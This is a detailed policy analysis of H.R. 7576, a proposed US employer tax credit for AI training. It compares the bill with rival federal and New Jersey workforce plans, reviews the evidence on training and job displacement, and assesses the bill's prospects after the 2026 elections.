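A short lesson can improve at least one kind of checking. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an experiment in which intelligence analysts judged whether each of 40 images was real or made by AI. An expert then spent 30 minutes showing them how to tell the difference, and they were more accurate on the next 40. Few office workers need this narrow skill. A similar lesson could teach an accountant to spot an invented figure in an AI-written summary, but whether it would work as well is untested.

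The largest reported gains come from teaching companies to reorganize their work. *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Some of them received information about how other companies had reorganized around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest.

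Most employers should not expect to double their revenue. The firms were start-ups, which can change how they work far more easily than a hospital or an insurer can, and revenue gains were largest among the top 10% of firms. The firms grew faster, but their demand for labor stayed the same. This is good evidence that AI training can help a business, but not that it creates jobs.

Under H.R. 7576, an in-house workshop teaching managers to reorganize a claims department around AI would probably qualify, but an outside course on the same subject would need accreditation.

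### How long do AI skills last?

AI companies replace their models every few months, so part of what a worker learns may be out of date within half a year. Most of the trials tested people right after the lesson, so they provide little evidence of how long the training stays useful. The intelligence analysts, for example, finished the whole experiment in 90 minutes.

*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a trial with a longer follow-up. Brief instruction in an introductory programming course improved how students used AI prompts to learn. The researchers tested the students again about six weeks later, on paper and without any AI tool. Such a test can measure what students remember about prompting, but not whether they still prompt that way when a deadline is near and a chatbot could give them a finished answer.

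Some skills should last longer than others. Tricks for getting one model to follow instructions may be useless with the next, which may not need them. Advice on spotting AI-made images will also become outdated as the images get better, and the analysts' lesson was based on a guide from 2024. The habit of checking a figure against its source should remain useful for as long as AI makes mistakes. Knowing which client data must stay out of a chatbot should also remain useful.

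A course also loses value as untrained colleagues catch up, because someone who uses a chatbot every week will learn much of what a beginners' course teaches.

How long a skill has to last depends on the cost of teaching it. Take the earlier example of a course that costs $2,000 per employee. Suppose it saves the employee one hour of work a week, worth $40 to the employer:

- without the credit, the course pays for itself in $2,000 ÷ $40 = 50 weeks
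- with the credit, it pays for itself in $1,400 ÷ $40 = 35 weeks

If the skill were useful for only 40 weeks, the course would save $1,600 of work and cost $2,000. The employer would buy it only with the credit, so the government would be subsidizing training that cost more than it was worth, unless the worker or a later employer also benefited.

A ten-minute lesson like the one for the law students doesn't have this problem. Ten minutes of a $40-an-hour worker's time costs $6.67, and the lesson pays for itself the first time it saves the worker ten minutes. The credit on that time would be $2, if the wages counted at all. An employer that won't give its staff such a lesson is unlikely to start for $2 a worker. The credit would matter mainly for longer, more expensive courses, and there is much less evidence that those work.

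### Retraining people who have lost their jobs

Training an employee to use AI could make her job more or less secure. It may help her keep up with colleagues who already use AI, but if it lets three people do the work of four, her employer may cut a position. None of the trials above tested whether training helped people keep their jobs.

Many of the people most likely to be displaced would also need something other than AI training. In *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey estimates that about 11 million US workers in shrinking occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. Only about one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Much of the growth in higher-paid work would be in healthcare, construction and management, and about 85% of growing jobs require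 a credential or certification. An office clerk who wants to become a nurse needs a nursing qualification, which H.R. 7576 would not subsidize.

The best evidence on retraining comes from public programs for job seekers. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 1.6 million spells of participation in federally funded training programs between 2012 and 2023. It compares trainees' earnings with those of similar people who received only help with their job search. Training raised earnings even for workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, although their gains were about 25% smaller than those of workers from less exposed occupations.

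AI-exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. This counts against a policy that would pay only for AI courses, but the comparison has limits. It classifies training by the occupation the trainee was aiming for, not by the content of the course, and most of the training took place before chatbots were in common use. People who sign up for training may also be more determined than those who ask only for job-search help, which would make all of the gains look larger than they were.

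An older study found less benefit from retraining after a layoff. In *Does Federally-Funded Job Training Work?*, Andersson, Holzer and colleagues (2013) studied people in two states who had used programs under the Workforce Investment Act, then the main federal job-training law, and compared those who received training with those who received only other services. In the program for adults in general, those who received training went on to have moderately higher employment and earnings. Training brought no such gains in the program for dislocated workers, who had lost their jobs through layoffs or plant closures.

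The two studies cover different years and use different comparison groups, so they don't directly contradict each other. One possible reason for the poor result is that laid-off workers, who often have years of experience in one trade, give up months of possible earnings to retrain and then start near the bottom of another. Together, the studies suggest that retraining can work for people whose old jobs are exposed to AI, but that Congress should not count on it to restore laid-off workers' pay.

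H.R. 7576 would not help these people once they had lost their jobs. At best, it would help a worker whose employer retrained her for another position before cutting her old one. The credit would cover that training, but the employer would get the same credit for training the colleagues who stayed instead.

### People who are never hired

AI may also be reducing employment without layoffs. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The researchers blame the gap on a lack of hiring, not layoffs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

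White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The estimate of 1.5 million is larger because it also counts expected growth that did not happen. It equals about 4.5% of the 33.4 million jobs predicted, so a slightly different trend line would change it a good deal. The researchers say that AI may not be the only cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have slowed hiring.

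RAISE US has interests on both sides of the question. It started with more than $500 million to spend on education and training, so it has a reason to stress the need for them. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*), which have little reason to blame AI for lost jobs.

Government data on young workers support the same conclusion. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the industries and states most exposed to AI in the ten quarters after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It held steady in less exposed industries. The main cause was a drop in hiring. Interest rates and other monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the decline, but apparently not how suddenly hiring fell. Some of the trends may have begun earlier, around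 the start of the pandemic.

H.R. 7576's credit covers only the training of a business's employees, so no business could claim it for training a graduate who is never hired. She would also get nothing from the bill if she paid for an AI course herself to improve her chances of being hired.

The credit could in theory encourage a company to hire a beginner by making her cheaper to train, but the incentive would be weak. Even if the company spent enough on her training to reach the $2,500 cap, it would gain only $1,975 after losing part of its deduction. If her starting salary were $50,000, that would be about 4% of her first year's pay. The company could get the same amount for training an existing employee, who might then use AI to do the routine work that it once hired graduates to do.

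## How does the bill compare with other plans to train workers for AI?

Besides H.R. 7576, members of Congress have recently introduced a series of bills on AI and jobs, many of which focus on training people whose jobs disappear, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The plans differ mainly in who would get the money and who would pay. The most similar plan would also give employers a tax credit but would calculate it very differently.

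### The Investing in American Workers Act

Senator Mark Warner and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, both Democrats, introduced this bill (S. 3489 and H.R. 6752) on December 16, 2025, about two months before H.R. 7576. It would create an incremental credit like the one Fitzpayne and Pollack proposed in 2018.

Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, an employer would add up its qualifying training costs for the year and subtract its average for the previous three years, adjusted for inflation. The credit would be 20% of the difference. If the employer had no qualifying costs in one or more of those years, the credit would instead be 10% of its qualifying costs for the current year.

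The bill has much stricter conditions than H.R. 7576:

- The worker's pay for the year cannot exceed 60% of a threshold that tax law uses to identify highly paid employees. The Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi puts the limit at $96,000.
- The training must lead to a credential on the state's official list, such as an industry certificate, a license or a degree.
- Meals, lodging and travel do not count.

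The training can take place at a community college, through an apprenticeship or in a program run by the employer. It does not have to involve AI. An employer could claim the credit for a welding certificate or a nursing degree, but not for a half-day workshop on writing prompts, which leads to no credential. The bill does not mention workers' pay during training. It covers "any expenditures for the qualified training", so the Treasury would probably have to decide whether wages count.

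The credit would apply only to tax years that begin after the bill becomes law. Unlike H.R. 7576, the bill would not let employers claim a credit for courses they had already finished.

Some employers that owe no income tax could also benefit. Tax-exempt organizations and businesses with annual receipts under $5 million could use up to $250,000 of credit a year against their payroll tax, but city governments could not. A nonprofit hospital that raised its qualifying spending by $400,000 could take $80,000 off its payroll tax, whereas it would get nothing under H.R. 7576.

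The rival bill also has a drafting problem. Its payroll tax option covers only the credit determined "under subsection (a)", which contains the 20% formula, while the 10% rate is in subsection (d). Read literally, this wording would prevent a small firm that had never paid for training from using its credit against payroll tax, even though the option seems designed to help such firms. The provision that adds the credit to the general business credit has the same flaw.

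### One employer under both bills

Suppose an employer has spent $100,000 a year on training for several years. It raises its spending to $120,000 and keeps it there. All of the spending qualifies under both bills, no cap applies and there is no inflation.

| Year | Spending | Average of the previous three years | Credit under the rival bill | Credit under H.R. 7576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $4,000 | $36,000 |
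| 2 | $120,000 | $106,667 | $2,667 | $36,000 |
| 3 | $120,000 | $113,333 | $1,333 | $36,000 |
| 4 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $36,000 |
| Total | $480,000 | | $8,000 | $144,000 |

In the first year, H.R. 7576 pays the employer $36,000, nine times the $4,000 it would get under the rival bill. But $30,000 of that is for training the employer was already buying. For the extra $20,000 spent on training, H.R. 7576 pays only $6,000, compared with $4,000 under the rival bill.

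If the employer would not have raised its training spending without a credit, H.R. 7576 costs the government $1.80 for each extra dollar of training over the four years, and the rival plan costs 10 cents. This comparison overstates the rival plan's advantage, because an employer offered $8,000 over four years is less likely to raise its spending than one offered $144,000.

### The trouble with a moving baseline

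The rival plan's credit shrinks because each year's spending becomes part of the baseline for the next three years. For some employers, this nearly cancels the incentive.

A company whose training budget is growing would earn some credit every year. If it spent an extra $3,000 this year, it would get another $600. But the extra spending would also raise its baseline by $1,000 in each of the next three years, cutting its credit by $200 each time. Those cuts add up to $600, so the company would gain only the use of the money in the meantime, worth about $55 at 5% interest. Under H.R. 7576, it would get $900, with no reduction in later years.

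A company with a flat budget does better. If it spends an extra $3,000 once and then returns to its usual level, it keeps the full $600 credit because it would have earned no credit in later years anyway. The incentive is therefore weakest for companies that keep expanding their training.

An incremental credit reduces deadweight, but those companies would still collect money for growth in training that would have happened without it. If a firm's training budget rises 10% a year because its workforce is growing at that rate, from $100,000 to $133,100 over three years, the firm earns a credit of about $4,550 in the last year without changing its plans.

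An employer could also gain by bunching its training into fewer years. One that spends $100,000 every year gets no credit. If it instead spent $400,000 every fourth year and a few dollars on a qualifying certificate in each of the other years, it would get a credit of almost $80,000 for the same total spending.

The few dollars matter because of the special rule for employers with a gap in their record. If the employer spent nothing in the years between, it would get the 10% rate, or $40,000. But a gap can help an employer whose record is otherwise steady. If the company in the table had skipped training in one of the three earlier years, it would get $12,000 in the first year instead of $4,000.

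The sponsors say they modeled the bill on the federal research credit. One version of that credit partly solves the problem by comparing this year's spending with half the average of the previous three years. With that baseline and a 20% rate, the growing company would give back only half of its $600. But the company in the table would get $14,000 in the first year, including $10,000 for training it was already buying.

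### Four years of records

To claim the rival credit, an employer would need records of its qualifying costs for four years. For each year, it would have to know which courses led to a listed credential and which trainees earned less than the pay limit. Many companies record training by department or supplier, so they would have to reconstruct this information.

Employers would also have a reason to search harder for this year's costs than for old ones, since every cost they miss from an earlier year lowers the baseline and raises the credit. The bill doesn't expressly require them to count costs the same way in all four years. It does borrow the research credit's rules for related companies and businesses that change hands, which H.R. 7576 lacks. It also directs the Treasury to create a simpler filing method for employers with receipts under $5 million.

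Virginia's experience suggests small employers would often decide $4,000 was not worth this effort. H.R. 7576 requires only the current year's records, and its larger payments would attract many more claims. That would help if employers trained more people as a result, but the English pilots suggest that most of the money could go to employers already providing the training.

A better bill might add the rival's pay limit, payroll tax option and start date to H.R. 7576. These changes would not make the credit much harder to use, whereas the rival's credential requirement would exclude many useful short AI courses.

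Both bills would also create a section 45BB of the tax code and add the 42nd credit to the general business credit, as the text of H.R. 7576 before the U.S. House of Representatives shows, presumably because both sets of drafters took the next free number. If Congress passed both, it would have to renumber one and decide whether an employer could claim both credits for the same course.

### The SKILL Act: paying for graduates

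A bill from Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, would pay employers for results rather than for how much they spend. According to *The SKILL Act*, Rep. Liccardo's one-page summary of the bill, employers would invest in college programs or registered apprenticeships that take less than two years. They could help write a curriculum, offer internships, or donate money or equipment. An employer would get a $2,500 credit for each student who completed the program and another $2,500 for each graduate it hired.

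Liccardo wants to extend a model that California's community colleges developed with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026). The bill would help people H.R. 7576 leaves out, including students looking for a first job and adults who have lost their jobs.

It would also cap credits at $500 million a year, divided among the states by population. That would pay for 200,000 program completions, or for 100,000 students whom the sponsoring employers trained and then hired. States would choose the programs and certify which businesses could claim the credits.

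The summary does not link the size of the credit to the amount invested. On those terms, a company that gave a college $50,000 of equipment for a program with 100 graduates could receive a $250,000 credit. State agencies would need to prevent such arrangements. Paying for completions could also encourage colleges to make courses easier to finish, although the hiring bonus gives employers some reason to care what graduates have learned. Employers would also collect that bonus for people they would have hired anyway.

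### Training accounts that workers control

The Skills Investment Act would let workers choose their own training. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, reintroduced it in December 2025. Their bill would expand Coverdell accounts, a type of tax-favored education savings account, to cover skills training throughout a person's life. Mid-career workers could contribute up to $4,000 a year tax-free, with a contribution limit of $10,000. An employer that paid into a worker's account would get a credit for 25% of its contribution.

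An employer that contributed $2,000 would get a $500 credit. The worker could spend the contribution on an AI course or on training as an electrician. This flexibility suits general skills, but it makes the credit less attractive to the employer, which might be paying for training that helps the worker leave.

Workers without spare income would benefit least. A worker in the 12% tax bracket would save $480 in income tax by contributing $4,000, while one in the 22% bracket would save $880. Many low-paid workers could not set aside $4,000 at all. The employer credit could help them, but only if their employers chose to contribute. The government would also pay when the money went into the account, whether or not any training followed.

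Congress accepted a similar idea in its 2025 change to 529 plans, which Klobuchar also sponsored.

### Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund

Warner's second, more ambitious plan, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create a five-year fund for workers, states, colleges and employers. The Labor Secretary would head a board of business, labor and public-sector members to advise on how to spend it.

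Much of the money would go to workers who had lost their jobs or were at risk of losing them, through individual accounts that pay approved training providers. Workers would not have to prove that AI was responsible. The priority groups also include recent graduates in fields where hiring has declined.

A separate set of grants would cover part of the cost of degrees and credentials for jobs in demand. Students would pay a third of the cost at the start and another third if they dropped out, so dropping out of a $6,000 program would raise a student's bill from $2,000 to $4,000. The penalty should discourage people from signing up casually, but it could also deter those who fear that illness or childcare might force them to stop.

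Employers could also get grants, on conditions far stricter than those of H.R. 7576. An employer would have to identify workers whose jobs AI was likely to change and explain how it would prioritize keeping or redeploying them over laying them off. It would then sign an agreement with the Labor Secretary that set targets, required it to consult the workers, and let the government recover the money if the employer broke the terms. The bill also requires that grants add to existing training spending rather than replace it. This rule is hard to enforce because officials would have to know what the employer would have spent without the grant.

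One small part of the plan could also help H.R. 7576. The fund could pay for a pilot that develops common standards and portable credentials for basic AI skills. The Treasury could then use those credentials to decide which AI courses qualify for the tax credit.

Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) argues that if federal tax policy supports the building of AI systems, it should also support the workers who have to adjust to them. Warner would raise the money by suspending immediate tax write-offs for AI data center equipment for five years. His training credit, by contrast, would create a new tax break for employers that train workers.

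But the change would mostly bring tax payments forward. Suppose a profitable company buys $1 million of servers. Today it can deduct the full cost at once and save $210,000. Under the usual schedule for computers, it would deduct $200,000 in the first year and save $42,000. The government would collect $168,000 more that year, then collect that much less over the next five years as the company took its remaining deductions. The fund's income would therefore depend on companies continuing to buy large amounts of equipment, and the government would collect less tax after the fund closed.

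Congress would also have to approve spending from the fund through its normal budget process, so the money could go unspent. The bill, S. 5055, went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to HRCI's *AI Workforce Legislation Introduced*.

### Kelly's tax on technology companies

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, 2026. It would make the largest technology companies pay directly. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes three new taxes, on digital advertising revenue, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits". The AI Horizon Fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time.

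Training would be only one of the fund's uses. It would also support paid routes into jobs that depend on human judgment, physical presence or personal relationships, help small businesses, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's former pay for 26 weeks. This plan assumes that many workers will need new jobs or income support, while H.R. 7576 mostly assumes that they will use AI in their current jobs.

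Senator Mark Kelly's collection of endorsements, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), quotes the civil rights leader Al Sharpton, who praises that bill for putting "real money behind job training". Gina Raimondo, who runs RAISE US, also welcomed it, although her organization's partners include large technology companies that might have to pay the bill's taxes.

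The tax on AI use may be the weakest part. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data, or roughly 1,700 words of plain text. A legal memo of that length might replace a day of a lawyer's work and count as one unit, while a 10-megabyte joke video would count as 1,000. The tax would therefore have little connection to lost jobs or to the amount of computing involved.

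Roll Call reported no estimate of what the taxes would raise, and the bill had no cosponsors the day after Kelly introduced it.

### New Jersey's plan

New Jersey, Gottheimer's home state, is considering a credit with a much higher rate. State Senator Andrew Zwicker promoted the Senate version, S4458, in September (Bergeron, 2026, *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill*). MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* treats S4458 as the same measure as Assembly bill A5316, which dates from June.

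The Assembly version of the New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act* (2026) would repay 100% of an employer's direct retraining costs, up to $1 million a year. The New Jersey bill lists tuition and instructors among these costs, but not wages. The worker must have held her position for at least a year and must move into a "materially different role" at the same company within 18 months. The training program needs either state approval or an industry-recognized credential.

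In the earlier example of 200 employees on a $1,200 course, New Jersey would pay the full $240,000 in fees if all of them moved into new roles, which is twice the credit under H.R. 7576. If they took the course to do their existing jobs better, New Jersey would pay nothing. Its credit is aimed more directly at preventing layoffs, but an employer that gets back every dollar has little reason to look for a cheaper course.

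The bill would also require employers with at least 100 workers to give 90 days' notice before using AI in a way they expect to eliminate, reduce or substantially change 25 or more positions. People who lost their jobs because of AI could get training grants of up to $6,000 a year for two years, plus 26 more weeks of unemployment benefits.

An existing state training fund would provide most of the money for those grants and benefits. The bill would set aside 15% of the fund's revenue for workers displaced by AI, while cutting the share for displaced workers in general from 25% to 12%. People who lost their jobs for other reasons could get less help. If the new account ran short, training grants would be funded last, after extended benefits and payments to people who had taken lower-paid jobs. A wave of layoffs could therefore use up the training money when more people needed it.

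### Making training tax-free for workers

The administration could help with part of the problem without a new law. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Treasury to clarify that many AI training programs can count as tax-free benefits under section 132 of the tax code. The Treasury does not appear to have issued that guidance as of early December 2026.

Section 132 exempts work-related training from tax, meaning training that a worker could have deducted as a business expense if she had paid for it herself. If her employer paid for a $2,000 course and the exemption did not apply, the $2,000 would count as pay. A worker in the 12% bracket would owe $240 in income tax and $153 in payroll tax, and her employer would owe another $153.

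Most employer-paid AI courses probably qualify already, either as work-related training or under the $5,250 exemption, so guidance would mainly reassure cautious employers. Guidance could help staff at nonprofits and public agencies as much as those at profitable companies, because the benefit does not depend on whether the employer owes income tax.

It would help people much less if they are changing occupations, like the warehouse clerk in the earlier example. The Treasury can explain the existing rule, but only Congress could drop the limit on training for a new trade.

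### The plans side by side

| Plan | Recipient | Rate or amount | Workers covered | Quality test | Source of money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 7576 | Employers | 30% of costs, up to $2,500 per worker | Any employee | Accreditation for outside courses; none in-house | General taxes or borrowing | In House Ways and Means Committee |
| Investing in American Workers Act | Employers | 20% of the increase in costs, or 10% of all costs after a year with none | Employees paid up to about $96,000 | Recognized credential | General taxes or borrowing | S. 3489 in Senate Finance Committee |
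| SKILL Act | Employers that support training programs | $2,500 per graduate, plus $2,500 if hired | Students and apprentices | State selection of programs | General taxes or borrowing, up to $500 million a year | Proposal public since June 2026 |
| Skills Investment Act | Workers, and employers that contribute | Tax-free saving of up to $4,000 a year; 25% employer credit | Account holders | Training must be an allowed expense | General taxes or borrowing | Before both chambers since December 2025 |
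| National Workforce Transition Fund | Workers, states, colleges and employers | Grants of varying size | Priority for displaced and at-risk workers | Provider standards; agreements with employers | Slower write-offs for AI data centers | S. 5055 in Senate Finance Committee |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Workers, job seekers and small businesses | Grants; benefits of at least 75% of former pay | Current and displaced workers | Varies by program | Taxes on large technology companies | Before the Senate since September 2026 |
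| New Jersey S4458 and A5316 | Employers and displaced workers | 100% of direct costs, up to $1 million per employer; grants of up to $6,000 a year | Employees changing roles; workers displaced by AI | State approval or industry credential | State taxes and an existing training fund | Before the legislature since June 2026 |
| AI Action Plan | Workers | No tax on the value of qualifying training | Employees whose training qualifies | Existing tax rules | General taxes or borrowing | No Treasury guidance apparent |

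## Who has backed or questioned the bill, and where does it stand?

H.R. 7576 is still in the House Committee on Ways and Means. The House referred it there on February 13, 2026, and the tracking site BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later action. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 7576* (2026), a page that helps people write to their representatives, also lists the referral as the latest step.

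Lawler became a cosponsor on the first day. Al Green, a Texas Democrat, joined him on March 17, according to the bill's House record. Including Gottheimer, the bill has three sponsors among the House's 435 voting members. A committee can take up a bill with few sponsors, but having more would give the committee's chair more reason to think the bill could pass.

Gottheimer, Lawler and Green all serve on the Financial Services Committee. None of them sits on Ways and Means, which has the bill, so they cannot vote on it or offer amendments to fix its drafting errors at the committee stage.

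### Google's endorsement

Google endorses H.R. 7576 as one of 24 bills that Anne Wall, the company's head of federal government affairs, lists in *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*. She puts it under the heading for bills that encourage people to adopt AI, rather than the one for bills that teach AI skills. She does not describe the credit or say what Google expects it to achieve.

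Google sells AI tools, so it stands to gain from training, which can bring in users, as it did in Chen and Bao's trial with law students. Wall cites Google's annual study with the research company Ipsos, in which people who used AI more were also more optimistic about what it could do. That does not prove that using AI makes people optimistic, since optimists may be quicker to try it.

Google also provides training. Wall mentions its AI Essentials course and says the company has trained 100 million people worldwide in digital skills. An employer that paid for AI Essentials as an outside course could claim the fee only if the course counted as accredited.

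Google could also claim the credit as an employer. If it spent $2,000 each on training 10,000 of its employees, it would receive $6 million in credits, worth $4.74 million after the lost deductions. Its endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the credit would help workers, though many of the other bills on the list would not pay Google in this way, such as those to improve data on jobs.

Wall's list also suggests that H.R. 7576 had no Senate version as of June 11, when Google last updated the post. She gives both House and Senate numbers for several bills, but only a House number for this one.

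It is not clear where business associations or other training providers stand. Many of their members would gain from the credit, but the groups may see little reason to campaign for a bill that no committee has scheduled, so their silence would not mean that they oppose it.

### Could training support grow fast enough?

In *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organization, Mittal and Manning review six bills on AI and jobs introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026, including H.R. 7576. They call the bills "first steps" and consider their effectiveness uncertain.

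Some of the proposals depend on working out which layoffs AI caused, and Mittal and Manning question whether anyone can do that reliably. H.R. 7576 does not have this problem, because an employer would not have to show that AI threatened anyone's job.

Their more relevant question for the credit is whether pilots, grants and employer tax credits could expand quickly enough if AI affects jobs faster, or more severely, than earlier technologies did.

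The tax credit in H.R. 7576 has an advantage over a grant program because government support would rise automatically with employers' claims, without another vote in Congress. Congress usually sets a budget for grants, and officials must stop when the money runs out. The supply of accredited courses would probably grow more slowly, so much of the early increase might come from in-house training of uneven quality.

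The credit would be of limited help in a sudden wave of layoffs, because a company cannot claim it for people who no longer work there. A company in trouble may also owe too little tax to use the credit it earns.

Mittal and Manning suggest that a fuller response would include stronger unemployment insurance and policies that can expand as AI's effects grow. A bill from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, follows that approach. It would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, CBS News reported in October. Officials could apply such a rule without deciding whether AI had caused the increase.

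H.R. 7576 has no such trigger, so its 30% rate would be the same whether AI displaced almost nobody or millions of people. Mittal and Manning also warn that overreacting to fears of job loss could misdirect money. A permanent credit carries that risk, since employers could keep claiming it long after AI training had become routine.

### Doubts about the benefit to workers

Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, questioned whether "everyday Americans will actually benefit" from the bill. It pointed out that Pinterest and the chemical manufacturer Dow both announced job cuts in January 2026 and partly blamed AI. The cuts illustrate the problem with a credit that an employer could keep after laying off the people it had trained, but they do not show whether training protects workers.

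The article also wrongly described the credit as a deduction for 30% of the cost. Employers can already deduct the full cost, so such a deduction would normally give them nothing extra.

Liberty Nation's article also covers a House labor subcommittee's February hearing on AI at work. Sharfuddin, the economist who has argued that the tax code favors machines, told members to make "measurement-first" policy. The hearing did not bring H.R. 7576 closer to a vote, because it concerned AI and employment in general and the subcommittee does not write tax law.

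### What labor groups have asked for

In spring 2026, 40 organizations sent Congress a letter about AI and work. The letter appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signers include the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, and unions of teachers, service workers and communications workers. The signers asked Congress to protect workers from harms such as discrimination and privacy violations, and to leave states free to set stricter rules than any federal law.

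In the letter, the groups urge the House Democratic commission on AI, which Gottheimer co-chairs, to give priority to the recommendations of members who understand labor protections. The letter is not about H.R. 7576 and does not mention training subsidies, so a union could sign it and also support the credit. If Gottheimer wants these groups to support a training credit, he may have to combine it with some of the protections they requested.

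Two union leaders have backed a rival plan, Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, welcomed its proposed tax on large technology companies. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, praised it for giving working people a say in how companies introduce AI. H.R. 7576 would instead pay for training out of general taxes or borrowing, and it would give workers no say in which courses their employers choose. Congress could add a requirement to consult workers without changing how the credit is calculated.

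### What the 2026 elections changed

Gottheimer won re-election in November with 62.6% of the vote. Lawler, the bill's only Republican sponsor, lost to Cait Conley, a Democrat, according to WAMC's *Democrat Conley flips New York's 17th Congressional District* (2026). He will therefore leave the House in January 2027.

Democrats will control both chambers from then on. *Democrats win sizable US House majority amid sweep of close races* (Shutt and Figueroa, 2026) reports that the party will regain the House. Gottheimer will move from the minority to the majority, whose members chair the committees and decide which bills the committees consider. That should make it easier for him to get a hearing on the bill.

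The bill will still need Republican votes, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. President Trump could also veto it. His administration has shown some interest in tax relief for AI training. Its AI Action Plan called for guidance on tax-free training benefits but did not propose a credit for employers.

Gottheimer will also face competition from other Democrats. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which would handle any tax credit, and is in line to become its chairman. His October bill would extend unemployment benefits. Warner and Kelly want to raise money from the technology industry's growth and spend much of it on workers who lose their jobs. These senators may give lower priority to a credit that requires little of employers in return.

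The bill's cost could also become a bigger obstacle. Previous Democratic majorities in the House have adopted a "pay-as-you-go" rule, which generally requires lawmakers to offset a tax cut with higher taxes or lower spending. If the new majority does the same, Gottheimer may have to find that money or persuade the House to waive the rule. In the earlier calculation, training one million workers a year would cost $4.74 billion over ten years.

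### A year-end tax package

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse. H.R. 7576 has almost no chance of passing as a standalone bill before then. House members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but this requires signatures from a majority (218) and has waiting periods. The House can also pass a bill quickly with a two-thirds vote, but it mostly uses this method for measures that few members oppose. Either way, the Senate would then have to act within days.

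Congressional leaders could instead add the credit to a larger tax bill without a committee vote on H.R. 7576. Such a bill could combine provisions from dozens of separate bills. It is uncertain whether Congress will pass one before it adjourns, and the credit is unlikely to be included because H.R. 7576 has three sponsors and no official cost estimate.

If leaders added the text unchanged, the Treasury would have less than four months to settle the questions the bill leaves open, because corporations that use the calendar year generally have to file their 2026 returns by mid-April 2027 unless they get an extension.

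### Reintroduction in 2027

Gottheimer could reintroduce the bill once the new Congress meets. It would get a new number, start without cosponsors and go back to the Ways and Means Committee. He would need another Republican partner to keep it bipartisan, and a member of that committee would be most useful.

Gottheimer has stayed active on AI policy. In September, he announced plans to help schools build AI labs and train teachers (Office of Representative Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Unveils Bipartisan Back-to-School Agenda for AI in K-12 Education*, 2026). Later that month, he and Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act (CBS News, *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*). Neither proposal is a tax credit for employers, but both suggest that he will keep working on AI in the next Congress.

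In a new version, he could correct the faulty cross-reference and clarify the cap. He would also have to reconsider the start date. If the credit still applied to tax years beginning after December 31, 2025, and Congress passed it in late 2027, employers could claim it for nearly two years of training they had already completed. Starting the credit in the first tax year after enactment would avoid this.

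### Absorption into another bill

The credit could also become law as part of another member's bill. The Investing in American Workers Act is the closest match, and lawmakers could merge the two credits. They could also adopt the yearly spending limit from Liccardo's SKILL Act, which would make the cost easier to predict.

Lawmakers could include the credit in a larger workforce bill alongside grants or unemployment benefits. Ways and Means would still have a say over the tax provisions, and the credit would compete with the other parts of the bill for money.

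The outreach campaign would be harder to separate from the rest of H.R. 7576, because its purpose is to tell employers about the credit. Lawmakers could rewrite it as a general campaign on AI training. Several bills on Google's list already aim to help small businesses use AI or train for it, so lawmakers might use one of those instead.
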